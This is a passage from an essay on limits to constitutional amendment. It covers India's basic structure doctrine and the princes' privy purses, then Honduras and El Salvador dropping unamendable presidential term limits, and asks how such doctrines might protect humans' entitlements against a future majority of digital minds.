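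That case was *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. v. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), in which the Supreme Court of India considered land laws from Punjab and Mysore. Six of the eleven judges held that Parliament could not abridge fundamental rights by amendment, even with a unanimous vote of both houses. Five of the six reasoned that Article 368 only lists the steps for amending the constitution. They thought the power to amend came from Parliament's general power to make laws, so an amendment was a law and the ban in Article 13 applied to it. The sixth, M. Hidayatullah, disagreed about the source of the power but also thought that Article 13 covered amendments.

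The landowners still lost because the Court applied its new rule only to future amendments. It did so to avoid the chaos of undoing the previous sixteen years of land reforms. Five judges also suggested that Parliament might call a constituent assembly to write a new constitution if it ever needed to abridge fundamental rights.

A human minority would have liked the *Golaknath* rule. Even a unanimous Parliament could not override it, so digital minds could not have defeated it by copying voters. But the rule protected every fundamental right equally, including a landlord's right to his estate, and would have made property owners' existing advantages permanent in a country where most people were poor. The suggestion about a constituent assembly also left a determined majority a way around the rule.

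### Thirteen judges and the power to destroy

Indira Gandhi's Congress party won a large majority in 1971 on a promise to end poverty, and Parliament answered *Golaknath* with a series of amendments. The 24th stated that Article 13 does not apply to amendments, and called Parliament's power to amend "constituent power", the term Sieyès had reserved for the people. The 25th barred courts from rejecting the state's payment for confiscated property as too small. It also added Article 31C, which exempted certain laws on the distribution of wealth from the rights to equality and to freedoms such as speech and movement. If such a law contained a declaration that it served this purpose, no court could review whether it did. The 26th ended the payments to India's former princes, and the 29th put two Kerala land reform laws into the Ninth Schedule.

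Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had gone to the Supreme Court in March 1970 to defend the monastery's land. The digest *Keshavanada Bharati Sripadalvaru v. State of Kerala* lists his claims, which invoked religious freedom and equality as well as property. Thirteen judges heard the case so that they could overrule *Golaknath*, which eleven judges had decided. On 24 April 1973 they overruled it and upheld the 24th Amendment, but held by seven votes to six that Article 368 does not let Parliament "alter the basic structure or framework of the Constitution". They struck down only the part of Article 31C that barred courts from checking a law's declared purpose.

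The argument for this limit is that a body cannot use a power it holds under a document to abolish that document. A constituent assembly made the constitution, which created Parliament and gave it the power to amend. The meaning of "amend" also supports the limit, since to amend something is to change it while it continues to exist. H.R. Khanna, the judge whose vote decided the case, thought that the old constitution had to survive an amendment without losing its identity, so Parliament could not turn a democracy into a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy under the name of amendment. A later judgment compared this to the rule that a party to a lawsuit may amend a pleading but not turn it into its opposite.

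The basic structure doctrine differs from *Golaknath* and from an eternity clause. As Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti* stresses, the doctrine makes no article unamendable and does not guarantee that a feature that is basic today will always be basic. Courts judge Parliament's amendments by how much they damage the constitution as a whole.

The six dissenters, led by A.N. Ray, answered that the text contains no such limit. The Constituent Assembly could have adopted one, since older constitutions, such as that of the United States, already made some rules unamendable. In the dissenters' view, the power to amend included the power to repeal, and Ray saw no legal distinction between essential and inessential features that could restrict it. They also argued that judges who drew such a line would be enforcing their own political preferences, and that a people unable to change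 its constitution lawfully might have to do so by revolution. The majority in *Golaknath* had already answered the argument about revolution, saying that an unlimited amending power does not prevent one if a government rules badly enough.

Roznai describes another argument for treating the amending power as constituent power, which is that an amendment produces rules of exactly the same kind as those in the original text. He rejects the conclusion because, on his theory, the people only delegate the amending power. His theory supports the majority, but a court can learn little from it about where the limits lie.

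The majority's reasons don't combine easily into one rule, because the judges wrote eleven separate opinions and split into three groups, one of which was Khanna alone.

| Judges | Limits on the amending power | The 29th Amendment, on Kerala's land laws |
|---|---|---|
| Sikri, Shelat, Grover, Hegde, Mukherjea, Reddy | Limits implied by the constitution as a whole | Valid if the listed laws left the basic structure intact |
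| Khanna | A limit in the meaning of "amendment" | Valid |
| Ray, Palekar, Mathew, Beg, Dwivedi, Chandrachud | No limits on content | Valid |

Thus one majority of seven supported the basic structure, and a different one upheld the 29th Amendment without conditions. T.R. Andhyarujina, who had been one of Kerala's lawyers, argued in a 2013 book that the first majority never really existed. According to The Wire, he pointed out that Khanna had rejected the implied limits that the other six accepted, and that the basic structure holding came from a stray sentence in Khanna's conclusions. Chief Justice Sikri put that sentence into a short summary of the majority's view, which nine judges signed and four refused to.

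In *Coelho*, the court read Khanna differently. It relied on his 1975 explanation that he had never placed fundamental rights outside the basic structure, and had discussed property at length only to show that that right was not part of it. Andhyarujina has a good case about what the thirteen judges agreed on in 1973. But later benches, including judges who had dissented, accepted the limit as law, and its authority now depends more on those decisions than on the vote count in the first.

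### Indira Gandhi's governments against the Court

The day after the judgment, the government chose Ray as the next Chief Justice. By custom the post went to the most senior judge, but Shelat, Hegde and Grover, who had all voted for the basic structure, were senior to Ray. All three resigned. The government had lost the case by one vote, and it could change the Court's membership more easily than it could change an unwritten rule.

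In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court set aside Gandhi's election to Parliament because of corrupt practices. Her government declared a state of emergency that month and imprisoned opposition leaders. While her appeal was pending, Parliament passed the 39th Amendment, which declared her election valid despite any earlier court ruling and required the Supreme Court to decide the appeal accordingly.

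Five judges heard the election case. Four of them had dissented in *Kesavananda* but accepted it as binding, and the Court struck the clauses down. Y.V. Chandrachud, one of the four, called the clauses an outright negation of equality because they put one person's election above the law that applied to everyone else's. This was the first use of the doctrine outside property and social welfare. Gandhi still kept her seat, because Parliament had also rewritten the ordinary election law retrospectively and the Court upheld that change. The statute had needed only a simple majority, while an amendment required two thirds.

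A few days later Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider *Kesavananda*, but he dissolved the bench after two days of argument. In 1976 the Court held that people detained under the emergency could not challenge the legality of their detention in any court. Khanna alone dissented, and the government passed him over for Chief Justice the following year.

Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment late in 1976, while many opposition politicians were still in prison. It added two clauses to Article 368. Clause 4 barred courts from questioning any amendment, past or future, "on any ground". Clause 5 declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. Another section widened Article 31C to cover laws serving any of the directive principles, which are policy goals that the constitution sets for the state but that courts cannot enforce. A government can claim that almost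 any law promotes public welfare, so the rights to equality and to the basic freedoms would no longer have protected people against most legislation.

Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977. The new government reversed much of the 42nd Amendment and took property off the list of fundamental rights. It also proposed requiring a referendum for changes to certain basic features, but the upper house rejected this, and the two clauses that the 42nd Amendment had added to Article 368 stayed in place. Gandhi returned to power in January 1980.

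The Supreme Court of India ruled on the clauses that year in *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980). The state had taken over a textile company's management in 1971 and later nationalised it, and Parliament had put the nationalisation law into the Ninth Schedule. The company also used the case to challenge the 42nd Amendment. Chandrachud, by then Chief Justice, wrote for four of the five judges. He reasoned that Parliament had only a limited power to amend and could not use that power to make it unlimited. In the words of the official summary, "The power to destroy is not a power to amend". He also held that the limit was itself a basic feature of the constitution, so Parliament could not remove it by amendment.

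The Court struck down clause 4 for a similar reason. P.N. Bhagwati, the fifth judge, explained that if no court could examine an amendment, the limits from *Kesavananda* would no longer exist in practice. The majority also struck down the wider Article 31C. The government's lawyers had asked the Court to save it by interpreting it narrowly, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had done with the surveillance amendments. Chandrachud refused. He reasoned that a court should take Parliament at its word when it amends the constitution, and he would not interpret an amendment to mean the opposite of its wording.

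*Minerva Mills* closes the two-step route that Portugal took. If the amending power has limits, a rule like this is needed, because otherwise Parliament could remove the limits whenever they stood in its way. Critics can still call the reasoning circular, because judges found the limit and then declared their own finding unamendable.

The judgment angered some politicians. The Rajya Sabha's *Supreme Court judgement in the Minerva Mils Case* (1980) records that in August 1980 a member of the upper house asked whether the government would nullify the judgment, which he thought undermined Parliament's role. The government never got it overturned. Clauses 4 and 5 still appear in official copies of the constitution, with a note that the Court has declared them invalid.

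### What the basic structure contains

No bench has issued a complete list of the features that amendments cannot destroy. In 1973 Chief Justice Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers, and federalism. Other judges in the majority added the unity of the nation, the dignity of the individual, and the duty to build a welfare state. Later decisions have added free and fair elections, the rule of law, the independence of judges, judicial review, Parliament's limited power to amend, and the balance between fundamental rights and the directive principles.

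The list also includes some fundamental rights, though the limit on Parliament often protects their underlying principle rather than their wording. *Coelho* relies mainly on the three articles that Indian lawyers call the golden triangle, which protect equality (Article 14), the basic freedoms (Article 19), and life and personal liberty (Article 21). It also mentions the ban on discrimination by religion, race, caste or sex, and the right to go directly to the Supreme Court to enforce fundamental rights.

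To decide whether a feature belongs on the list, judges use a test that Chandrachud proposed in the election case. They look at the feature's place in the constitution, its purpose, and what denying it would do to the constitution as the basis of the country's government. The test is sensible, but two careful judges could easily reach different answers.

The right to property failed this kind of test in *Kesavananda*, and Parliament later demoted it to an ordinary legal right. A share of national resources reserved for humans would therefore be as exposed to amendment in India as in Germany. A minimum income might be better protected, because the Court reads the right to life as a right to live with dignity, which covers more than physical survival. But the Court has not recognized an individual claim to a calculated minimum on this basis, as German law does, and most of the constitution's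 promises about welfare are among the directive principles, which courts cannot enforce.

Equality is now so central to the basic structure that it could also work against humans. Article 14 promises equality before the law to "any person". If courts accepted digital minds as persons, a privilege for humans would need a justification that the Court has never had to consider. In a 2006 judgment that *Coelho* quotes, the Court said that individuals have basic rights because they are "members of the human race". Like the German formula about the human species, this would favour humans if taken literally, but the Court meant only that rights are not a gift from the state.

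### How a court tests a new amendment

*Coelho* sets out the steps for reviewing a law that Parliament has placed in the Ninth Schedule. The judges first ask whether the law violates a fundamental right and, if so, whether the violation damages the basic structure. The law is invalid only if it does both. They look at the law's effect rather than its form, and the more the law restricts a right, the stronger the state's justification must be. The test applies to laws added to the Schedule since 24 April 1973, the date of *Kesavananda*, because from then on Parliament knew its power was limited.

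When an amendment changes one right without removing the others, the Court asks whether the essence of that right survives. It is stricter with the Ninth Schedule, because placing a law there removes every fundamental right as a ground for challenge. The Court can uphold a limited exception for a defined purpose. In *Minerva Mills*, Chandrachud accepted that Parliament might exclude equality and the basic freedoms from a defined field of legislation in the public interest, but not from an open-ended range of laws.

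He also saw that Parliament can make a right disappear by removing it completely in one area or by weakening it a little in every area. An Indian court could therefore object to the gradual removal of an entitlement more easily than the German court, which asks whether each modification has good reasons. But cases arrive one at a time, so somebody has to persuade the judges to add up the earlier losses.

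The Court has seldom struck down an amendment. Of more than a hundred amendments since 1950, it has struck down parts of four (the 25th, 32nd, 39th and 42nd) and, in 2015, all of the 99th, on the appointment of judges, for violating the basic structure. It struck down parts of two others because the states had not ratified them. The Court has upheld the abolition of the princes' payments and, in 2022, a quota for poorer people outside the groups that already had quotas.

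Almost all the provisions the Court struck down would have stopped courts from reviewing something, let the government override a tribunal, or changed who chose the judges. They were not attempts to take a benefit away from a group. This record suggests that the Court is willing to defend its own role, which an outnumbered minority would need. It is much weaker evidence that the Court would defend a minority's income or land.

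The doctrine also doesn't directly limit ordinary statutes, which matters for copied voters. In a 2024 case about Islamic schools in Uttar Pradesh, the Court held that nobody can challenge an ordinary statute merely for violating the basic structure; the challenger must show that it breaches a particular provision or exceeds the legislature's powers. As in Germany, an ordinary statute could make digital minds citizens. The Court would then have no amendment to test, and humans would have to find a specific article that the statute violated.

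### Unelected judges and temporary majorities

The main criticism of the doctrine is that judges gave themselves the final say over amendments without any authority in the text. The advocate Raju Ramachandran has called it undemocratic for this reason, and wrote in 2000 that India no longer needed it. The history of the founding supports the critics. Provincial legislatures elected most of the Constituent Assembly, and only a minority of adults could vote for those legislatures, whereas all adults have been able to vote for every Parliament since 1952. The Assembly also served as the country's first Parliament, and in that role it passed the First Amendment, which cut back the right to property that its own members had written about sixteen months after that right took effect. This makes it awkward to argue that later Parliaments betrayed the founders' instructions.

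The early cases are also an uncomfortable precedent because the people who first asked for limits on amendment were landowners, who feared a majority made up largely of people with little or no land. Humans who wanted to protect their share of the economy from a digital majority would be making much the same request. Whether they deserved more sympathy would depend on how much they owned and how badly the digital minds needed it.

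In *Coelho*, the Court answered the democratic objection by arguing that the body that makes an amendment cannot also judge whether it stayed within its limits. This is a good argument against clause 4 of Article 368, but it also applies to the judges, who both define the basic structure and decide when Parliament has violated it.

Defenders of the doctrine point to 1976, when a government that had jailed its opponents tried to bar courts from reviewing any future amendment. Without the doctrine, courts would have had no legal ground for annulling the clauses that barred review, and a later government with two thirds of Parliament could have used those clauses to postpone or abolish elections. Sudhir Krishnaswamy, in *Democracy and Constitutionalism in India* (2009), defends the doctrine as a legitimate interpretation of the constitution as a whole, which partly answers the complaint that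 the text states no such limits on amendment.

Voters defeated Gandhi, and the judges should not be credited with ending the emergency. They let her keep her seat in 1975 and failed to protect the detainees in 1976. They did help in 1980, when they annulled the clauses even though she was back in office with about two thirds of the lower house. The doctrine seems to have worked as a backup to elections, in a country where a government could still lose one. Elections would no longer provide that primary protection if a faction could copy its own voters.

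The doctrine still has political opponents. In January 2023 Vice President Jagdeep Dhankhar questioned the *Kesavananda* decision. The opposition Congress party, whose own government had once fought the decision, called his remarks an extraordinary attack on the judiciary, according to a Deccan Herald headline. That April the Supreme Court marked the judgment's fiftieth anniversary with a web page containing all the opinions and written submissions. According to Bar and Bench's *Kesavananda Bharati* news page, Justice B.R. Gavai, who became Chief Justice in 2025, said in August 2024 that the judgment was a milestone for social and economic justice. When the government introduced a bill in August 2025 to remove ministers who had spent thirty days in custody, opposition members objected that it would violate the basic structure. Both sides could accept the doctrine and still disagree about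 whether it barred the bill.

Under the Court's own practice, only a larger bench can overrule a decision of thirteen judges. Eight judges on a bench of fifteen could therefore abolish the doctrine without a vote in Parliament.

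## India's princes: a guaranteed entitlement abolished in the name of equality

India's former princes brought the clearest test of whether the basic structure doctrine protects a small group's special entitlement, and they lost. When British rule ended in 1947, about 554 princely states held 28% of India's population. Their rulers could legally join India or Pakistan, or stay independent. Almost all of them signed over defence, foreign affairs and communications to India, and they later gave up governing their states altogether. In return, the Indian government guaranteed each ruler an annual tax-free payment, called a privy purse, and let him keep his titles and personal privileges.

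The ruler of the small state of Kurundwad Junior received 49,720 rupees a year and the Maharaja of Mysore received 2.6 million, according to Justice Pandian in *Shri Raghunathrao Ganpatrao vs Union Of India* (1993), the main judgment in the case the princes eventually brought. The purses totalled about 58 million rupees a year, and the total was due to fall with each generation.

Three provisions of the 1950 constitution contained the promise. Article 291 exempted the purses from income tax and charged them to the central government's main fund, so Parliament did not vote on them each year. Article 362 required legislatures and governments to have due regard to the rulers' privileges. Article 366(22) defined a ruler as someone the President recognised as one. Vallabhbhai Patel, who had led the negotiations, told the Constituent Assembly that the purses were a small price for a bloodless revolution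 and that failing to pay them would be a breach of faith.

### How Parliament ended the payments

The governing Congress party resolved in 1967 to abolish the purses. In a 1968 debate in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, one member argued that any assurance to the princes that contradicted the constitution had lapsed in 1950, because all citizens were now equal before the law. But the same constitution contained the assurances.

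In September 1970 the lower house passed an amendment abolishing the purses, but three days later it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The next day the President signed an order withdrawing recognition from every ruler. The government reasoned that rulers who were no longer recognised could not claim a purse.

Several princes challenged the order in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji Raoscindia Bahadur vs. Union of India* (1970), usually called the *Scindia* case. The Supreme Court of India struck the order down, with two of the eleven judges dissenting. It held that the President could not use his power of recognition to abolish rulership while Articles 291 and 362 remained in force. The payments resumed. J.C. Shah, writing for the majority, held that the duty to pay came from Article 291, not the old agreements with the rulers. This helped the princes,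 because another article barred courts from hearing disputes about the agreements. But it also meant that their purses depended on a single article that Parliament might repeal.

On the day of the judgment, members of the upper house asked whether the government would seek another two-thirds vote or dissolve the lower house, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supreme Court's Judgment on Presidential Order re derecognition of Princes* (1970). Indira Gandhi called an election and won it. In the statement of reasons for the Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971), she described the purses as incompatible with "an egalitarian social order". The amendment repealed both articles and ended the recognition of rulers and all rights to a purse. The two-thirds rule had prevented the executive from acting alone, but it delayed the majority by less than sixteen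 months.

The purses cost about a tenth of a rupee per inhabitant a year, so expense can hardly have been the main motive for abolishing them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a rich digital majority could leave humans a tiny share of resources while giving up almost nothing itself. The arithmetic is correct, but the princes' share was also tiny, and the majority objected to the rank it represented.

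### A founding promise against equal citizenship

Raghunathrao Ganpatrao, a former co-ruler of Kurundwad Junior, challenged the 26th Amendment in August 1972. The judges who decided *Kesavananda* the next year left his claim to a smaller bench, which did not rule on it until February 1993, twenty-one years after the claimants lost their purses.

The rulers' lawyers argued that the guarantees belonged to the basic structure because India had come into being through them. Without the rulers' consent, its territory, population and legislatures would all have been different. The exchange was fair, and the rulers had kept their side by surrendering their states. The drafters had written "guaranteed" into Article 291 and kept the payments out of Parliament's annual votes, which suggested that they meant the promise to last. The lawyers said that by repealing the article, Parliament had turned a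 constitution that honoured solemn pledges into one that broke them. They also quoted Shah, who had called rulership an integral part of the constitutional scheme.

All five judges upheld the amendment. Pandian, writing for four of them, replied that every provision is an integral part of a constitution, even those it labels temporary, but that not every provision is essential. India kept its identity without the purses. This is surely right under the Court's test, which concerns the character of the whole constitution, not how much a promise matters to the people who received it.

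Pandian's treatment of the history is less convincing. He wrote that the states could have become part of India even without the rulers' agreement, because their subjects were demanding it. The purses were therefore, in his view, a political pension and not payment for a sacrifice. Popular movements did put many rulers under pressure, and S. Mohan, the fifth judge, listed threats of force among Patel's methods. But Patel had told the Assembly that nothing compelled the rulers to merge their states. Pandian's argument also depends on what could have happened, yet elsewhere in the judgment he declined to make surmises about "ifs" and "buts" when the princes' lawyers invited him to.

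In *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao etc. etc. v. Union of India* (1993), the Supreme Court of India held that a moral obligation to keep the promise to the princes does not turn into a legal one, and that the morality of an amendment is for legislators to judge. It also used Shah's reasoning against the princes. If the duty to pay them came only from Article 291, it ended when the article was repealed. Mohan was more candid about the princes' loss, accepting that the repeal might have cancelled a fair exchange, but he gave priority to the people's will to establish an egalitarian society.

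The princes also argued from equality. One of their lawyers, R.F. Nariman, said they were a class apart and that equality forbids treating unequal people as equals. Another, D.D. Thakur, compared them with groups that have special constitutional provisions, such as the people of Jammu and Kashmir, the tribes of the north-east with their own district councils, and religious minorities. The Court answered Nariman by appealing to common citizenship and to fraternity, one of the aims in the constitution's Preamble. It said that any measure that brought about equality was welcome and that there was "no legitimacy" in the case for princely privilege. It called the provisions Thakur cited irrelevant, but did not explain how they differed from the privy purses.

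The judges held that Parliament could abolish the purses, not that equality required it to. The payments had existed alongside the right to equality for over twenty years, and Pandian attributed to Parliament the view that keeping them permanently would be incompatible with a republic. A human entitlement in a country's original constitution would probably have a similar status. Courts would find it difficult to annul, but a majority that repealed it could claim to be serving the basic structure. An entitlement added later by amendment would face a further danger, because a court could find that the amendment itself violated equality.

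### A quota that left out some of the poor

The Supreme Court of India considered an amendment of that kind in *Janhit Abhiyan versus Union of India* (2022). The 103rd Amendment, of January 2019, allows the state to reserve up to 10% of government jobs and of places in education for "economically weaker sections". India already had quotas for the Scheduled Castes, whose members other Hindus had treated as untouchable, for the Scheduled Tribes, and for Other Backward Classes, which the state considers socially and educationally disadvantaged. Parliament excluded everyone who qualified for these older quotas from the new one, however poor they were.

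All five judges accepted poverty as a basis for a quota, but they split three to two over excluding groups that already had quotas, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *How the Supreme Court Used the Basic Structure Doctrine*. Dinesh Maheshwari, in the majority, reasoned that the amendment did not reduce the excluded groups' existing quotas. He argued that a quota can help its target group only by keeping others out, as the older quotas did with poor people from other castes, and that opening the new quota to groups that already had one would give them an excessive advantage. Even if the amendment did alter equality, he thought it was a moderate restriction for a valid purpose and did not go far enough to damage the basic structure. According to The Hindu, one majority opinion also found that the amendment was not broad enough to destroy equality and did not change its identity.

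S. Ravindra Bhat dissented for himself and Chief Justice U.U. Lalit. He argued that Parliament had chosen the beneficiaries by their poverty and then turned away equally poor people because of the group they were born into. The older quotas exist to offset generations of wrongs against whole communities, he reasoned, so the state could not use them as a reason to deny those communities help with poverty. Bhat held that non-discrimination and non-exclusion are part of the equality that no amendment may destroy. Rediff (2022) quotes him regretting that the Court had, for the first time in seven decades, approved an "avowedly exclusionary and discriminatory principle".

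Bhat's argument seems stronger. Maheshwari's worry about a double advantage would justify limiting each applicant to one quota, but not barring poor applicants from the new quota because of their caste. Bhat also warned that a later Parliament could give preferences to communities based on descent and defend them by calling the beneficiaries a class apart. Nariman had used the same description for the princes, without success.

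The majority's reasoning could help humans at first. Maheshwari wrote that the constitution approves every form of affirmative action. If so, the Supreme Court Observer comments, no amendment offering affirmative action could fail for damaging equality. A guarantee for humans in that form might well survive. But a digital majority could use the same reasoning to exclude humans from each new benefit, on the ground that humans already had one of their own. Maheshwari also described quotas as exceptions to equality that cannot themselves be basic features. On that view, the doctrine would allow Parliament to create a human quota but would not prevent a later Parliament from abolishing it.

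### Reasons that humans could offer

When equality is part of the unamendable core, a special entitlement needs a justification consistent with equality. The princes' royal descent and the promise made to them at the country's founding did not qualify. In 2022, the Supreme Court accepted poverty as a justification, and even the dissenting judges agreed on that point. India's caste quotas redress past wrongs, and its protections for tribes and religious minorities can be justified by those groups' vulnerability.

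Need is the best of these reasons for humans, because an income on which a digital mind could live comfortably might leave a human destitute. Nariman's principle that equality forbids treating unequal cases alike is much more persuasive here than it was for the princes, because it rests on a physical difference, the human need to eat, which no amendment can remove. Only law and history had set the princes apart from other citizens, and Parliament could remove that difference by repealing an article.

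But need justifies giving people only what they need. It would support a minimum income for humans who would otherwise go without, but hardly a payment to those who own valuable property. It does not justify a fixed tenth of all resources or extra votes. A digital mind with comparable needs, perhaps one that requires expensive computing to function, could demand the same help.

Past wrongs would support few human claims, because digital minds would not have oppressed humans for generations before gaining the vote. People might well have owned digital minds, made them work without pay and deleted them. If those minds had moral status, they would have the stronger case for compensation. Workers who had lost their livelihoods to AI could ask for redress for that loss, but their claim would not extend to every human.

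Vulnerability is harder to assess. Humans would be a permanent minority, but so were the princes, and the Court gave that no weight. Humans would therefore have to identify a harm that equal rights do not prevent. One example is a lawful decision to turn farmland over to data centres, which would deprive humans of food without taking anything that digital minds need. A court could accept special protection against such decisions and still refuse humans a veto over everything else. Even that protection might not be secure, since European judges have found that reserving offices for particular ethnic groups violates equal rights, even though the reservation was part of a peace settlement.

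Humans might also appeal to Bhat's account of fraternity, which he based on the birth, physical limits and death that all humans share. Like the German formula about the human species, this would exclude digital minds if taken literally. But Bhat also described fraternity as respect for differences, and judges who already recognised digital minds as citizens would probably rely on that description instead.

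The comparison with the princes fails most clearly for a subsistence minimum. The princes inherited power over other people, and they kept their private property and equal citizenship when they lost the purses. A minimum income gives nobody power over anyone else, and a human who lost it might lose the means to stay alive. The comparison is closer for a large fixed share of wealth or power. Humans would hold that share by birth, and it would be, in Gandhi's phrase about the purses, "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

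The parallel is closest if humans hand over control of the state in exchange for a constitutional guarantee. The princes made such a bargain, in writing, while they still had something to withhold. By the time Parliament cancelled the payments, they had no states left to take back, and the Court treated the bargain as a moral matter outside its jurisdiction.

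## Honduras and El Salvador: unamendable term limits that were removed

The constitutions of Honduras and El Salvador both barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and explicitly made that ban unamendable. Yet Honduran presidents have been able to run again since 2015. Salvadoran presidents have been able to seek a second consecutive term since 2021, and any number of terms since 2025. Neither country first adopted a new constitution, the only legitimate way to remove an unamendable rule under Roznai's theory.

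### The Honduran clauses and the removal of Zelaya

Under Article 239 of the Honduran constitution of 1982, a president could serve one four-year term and never hold the office again. Article 374 forbade amending this rule or Article 374 itself, which ruled out the two-step repeal that Portugal used. Article 239 also stripped anyone who proposed a change of public office immediately and barred them from holding another for ten years. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, calls this the "poison pill clause". Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*, a study of how the limit was removed, add that the criminal code made promoting re-election punishable by five to ten years in prison.

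Manuel Zelaya, who became president in 2006, wanted a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents suspected that he meant to stay in office, which he never admitted. In 2009 he pressed on with a non-binding vote on whether to call the assembly, although courts had ruled the vote illegal. Early on 28 June soldiers came to his house and forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. Later that day Congress declared that he had lost office by violating Article 239, and made its own president, Roberto Micheletti, president of the country.

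The constitution gave Congress no power to remove a president. Landau and two colleagues, who analysed the events for the country's truth commission, concluded that Zelaya had broken the law by pushing ahead with the vote, and that Congress and the army had broken it by removing him. Other lawyers defended the removal. *Marsteintredet on Honduras* describes the ban on promoting re-election as a legal pretext for the removal. This seems right, because Hondurans were due to elect Zelaya's successor that November, on the same day that he proposed for an official referendum on the assembly, so the plan could hardly have given him a second term straight away. Congress had used a clause against amendments to punish a president for trying to replace the constitution, which Roznai thinks no clause can forbid the people to do.

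### A court sets aside the original constitution

In late 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández of the governing National Party, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber after they voted to strike down a law on purging the police. Congress did not yet have the power to impeach anyone, and tried to fix this afterwards by amending the constitution. A former president and fifteen National Party legislators later asked the new judges to annul the term limit, and the judges did so on 22 April 2015.

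The chamber held that the term limit violated human rights, including voters' free choice and freedom of speech. It could not use the usual argument for annulling an amendment, that the amending body exceeded its mandate, because the assembly that wrote the rest of the constitution had also written the limit. It accepted that all the constitution's provisions had the same rank, but claimed that a court could decline to apply one of them to keep the whole text coherent. It also reasoned that the limit no longer served the purpose it once had, and cited the truth commission's finding that the limit's rigidity may have contributed to the crisis of 2009.

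Landau and colleagues ask whether the usual defences of judge-enforced limits on amendment could justify such a ruling. One defence is Roznai's argument from delegation, and another is that the limits stop leaders from using amendments to entrench themselves. Neither fits the Honduran case easily, since the term limit came from the constitution's makers and removing it helped the president in office. Landau and colleagues agree with the constitutional scholar Richard Albert that the ruling was a "dismemberment" of the constitution, because the provisions were so fundamental to it. They expect more claims of this kind. In 1951, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already quoted with approval a Bavarian ruling that some principles bind even the makers of a constitution, though it has never declared any part of the Basic Law void.

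The free speech argument had some force against the rule that punished people for proposing a change. In I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, Landau and Brian Sheppard doubt that even this rule was bad enough to annul, and point out that its defects gave no reason to strike down the term limit. The chamber could have allowed Hondurans to argue about re-election while still forbidding it. The claim about voters' free choice was also weakened in 2021, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded in an advisory opinion that indefinite presidential re-election is contrary to representative democracy and to states' obligations under the American Convention on Human Rights.

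Hernández, who had become president in 2014, won a disputed second term in 2017.

A human entitlement would be more vulnerable to this kind of ruling than the term limit was, because digital citizens who received less than humans would have a more obvious human rights complaint, or something like one, than politicians who wanted a second term. On the Honduran reasoning, a court could set aside an original guarantee for humans without any amendment, by holding that it conflicts with the right to equality in the same constitution. India's Parliament, by contrast, needed the votes of two thirds of its members to end the princes' payments.

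### El Salvador's Article 248

El Salvador had an earlier unamendable term limit, which *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo 2025) traces to the constitution of 1886. That constitution banned consecutive terms and forbade amendment of the ban. In 1939 the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez replaced it with one that repeated the ban but let the legislature extend his term "on this one occasion only". He obtained a further exception in 1944, the year his regime collapsed.

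El Salvador's 1983 constitution has several overlapping safeguards for alternation, the principle that the presidency must pass from one person to another. As first adopted, Article 152 barred anyone who had been president in the previous term from running, and Article 154 forbade a president to stay "even for one more day" after five years. Article 75 stripped citizens of their political rights if they promoted re-election. Article 88 describes alternation as essential to the form of government and adds that violating it "compels insurrection". Article 248, which sets out how to amend the constitution, prohibits amending the provisions on alternation.

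The judges enforced these rules for most of this constitution's history. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber, a five-member panel of the Supreme Court, held that a former president had to wait two full terms before running again. In 2020 it added that Article 248 prohibited amending this waiting period.

Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019, and in 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, while its allies held another eight. On its first day, 1 May 2021, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. Its stated reason, according to Hernández (2025) in *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador*, was to protect the public from the judges' rulings on the pandemic. That evening the judges issued an order, the Sala de lo Constitucional's *Mandamiento judicial de inconstitucionalidad 1-2021* (2021),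 in which they described the vote as an attempt to dismiss them. The Assembly appointed replacements the same day. According to Olmedo, it gave the dismissed judges no hearing and ignored the constitution's procedure for choosing new ones.

Four months later the new judges ruled that a president could serve two consecutive terms. A citizen had brought the case under Article 75, asking the court to take away a person's political rights for promoting re-election. The Sala de lo Constitucional (2021) dismissed the case and accused the previous judges of misinterpreting the constitution. It held that the ban applied only to the previous president and not to the one in office, although for the 2024 election the natural reading of "the immediately preceding term" was Bukele's own term, which began in 2019. The court's reading makes the ban almost pointless, because it lets a president who can use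 the state's resources run again while excluding a predecessor who has already left office. Bukele relied on the ruling to run again and began his second term in June 2024.

In both countries, the rule that punished advocates of re-election gave judges a way to weaken the term limit. Honduran judges said the rule violated free speech, and Salvadoran judges used a case brought to enforce the rule. Drafters of a human entitlement would do better to leave people free to argue against the entitlement.

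### One legislature instead of two

The 2021 ruling still did not allow Bukele a third consecutive term. His party needed to amend the constitution to permit one, and Article 248 required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, with an election in between.

The Assembly had already made large majorities easier to obtain. In June 2023 it passed an ordinary statute that cut the number of seats from 84 to 60 and changed the formula for allocating them. Sánchez reports in *Una Constitución de El Salvador a la medida de Nayib Bukele* that Nuevas Ideas won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024, raising its share from two thirds to nine tenths.

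On 29 April 2024, in its last days, the Assembly voted to let a single legislature both approve and ratify a constitutional amendment. Voters had already elected the next legislature in February, so they could not consider the proposal before choosing who would ratify it. El Salvador Now's *Unconstitutionality lawsuit filed over the reform of Article 248 of the Constitution* (2024) reports that a group of citizens sued in May, arguing that the Assembly had not followed due process. The new legislature ratified the change on 29 January 2025. Amnesty International warned that it let the ruling party change the constitution quickly and without proper deliberation.

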